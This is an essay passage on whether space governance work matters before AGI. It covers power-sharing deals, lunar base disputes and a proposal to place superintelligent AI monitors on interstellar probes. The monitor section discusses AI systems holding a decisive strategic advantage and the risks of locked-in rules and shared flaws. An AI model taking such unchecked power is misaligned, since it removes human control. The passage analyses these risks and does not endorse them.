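The main objection to early work on space governance is that AGI could make it irrelevant. 80,000 Hours warns that later decisions may "wash out" such work, and that transformative AI makes this more likely because it could change both the political order and the technology. AI will also probably arrive before widespread space settlement, since settlement seems to depend on the automation AI would bring. On this view, people worried about space should work on AI.

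In an online discussion, a space governance researcher agreed that specific regulations made before AGI would probably not matter much, especially in the worst cases, and planned to devote only part of a research program to them. But the researcher expected the values of the leading space powers to matter a great deal, and some parts of a governance framework to survive. Methods of coordination that still worked as space actors grew in number and power would be the most useful. Space could also be a place to test forms of governance, such as rules that adapt to new evidence, before applying them to AI.

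This reply supports only a more modest case for early work. A country that was used to consulting others might continue to do so after AGI, but habits are weak protection if one side no longer needs the other's consent. 80,000 Hours points out that the US Constitution has survived a more than 100-fold increase in population. That is encouraging, but no group in that period gained anything like a billion times more energy than its rivals.

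A better argument for acting early is that some agreements, including those to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people work on them beforehand, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* observes. Until one side wins the race, each has a reason to share as insurance against losing, but the winner has no such reason afterwards. MacAskill writes, in discussing a possible deal between the United States and China, that a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Even if the two sides made a deal beforehand, the loser would need some way to hold the winner to it.

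Another reason to wait, which 80,000 Hours notes, is that governments might lock in worse rules now than they could write later with a better understanding of the problem. This objection is strong against a permanent division of space, but much weaker against a delay or a law that expires.

*Space Governance is not a cause area* (JordanStone, 2025), a post its author admits is an unrefined draft, argues against treating space governance as a separate goal. It compares space governance to international policy, a specialism that people apply to other problems such as war between great powers, and concludes that practitioners should concentrate on building networks and a professional field. If that is right, the best place for a limit on space resources may be an agreement about AI that space lawyers help to write.

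In a comment below the post, JordanStone still listed problems that could become serious by the 2030s. The first was the lunar south pole, where the United States and the China–Russia partnership both want to build bases but disagree about how to claim sites. That dispute will test whether rival powers can share a valuable place while neither is far ahead. Another commenter, David T, replied that the difficulty with such problems was coordination and enforcement more than neglect. For example, governments know that testing anti-satellite weapons is a terrible idea but have tested them anyway.

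### AI monitors on every probe

Enforcement becomes even harder beyond the solar system, where news of a violation could take thousands or millions of years to arrive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to monitor the colony and prevent a short list of extreme harms: seizing other people's resources, risking the destruction of the universe, and creating suffering on an astronomical scale. The AI would also stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of itself, but would otherwise let the colonists govern themselves.

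The idea comes from a supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

The monitors would themselves hold extraordinary power. Each would need a decisive strategic advantage within its colony, and might have to watch every large industrial facility and any new superintelligent AI. People could update the rules through a legitimate process, such as a vote, but whoever controlled that process would have power over every colony. Forethought's authors acknowledge that bad rules could become locked in. They also warn that if the monitors were identical, one bug could affect them all, while using many designs would raise the chance that at least one was flawed. They would probably oppose their own proposal without strong guarantees that the monitors would enforce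 only the narrow rules.

Even monitors that worked perfectly wouldn't stop a first mover from taking most of the solar system, because they would start work only when probes left it. They would then protect existing property rights, including the first mover's. The authors want careful reflection before anyone makes the rules permanent, and suggest delaying the probes to allow time for it, but they leave open how people would choose what to prohibit.
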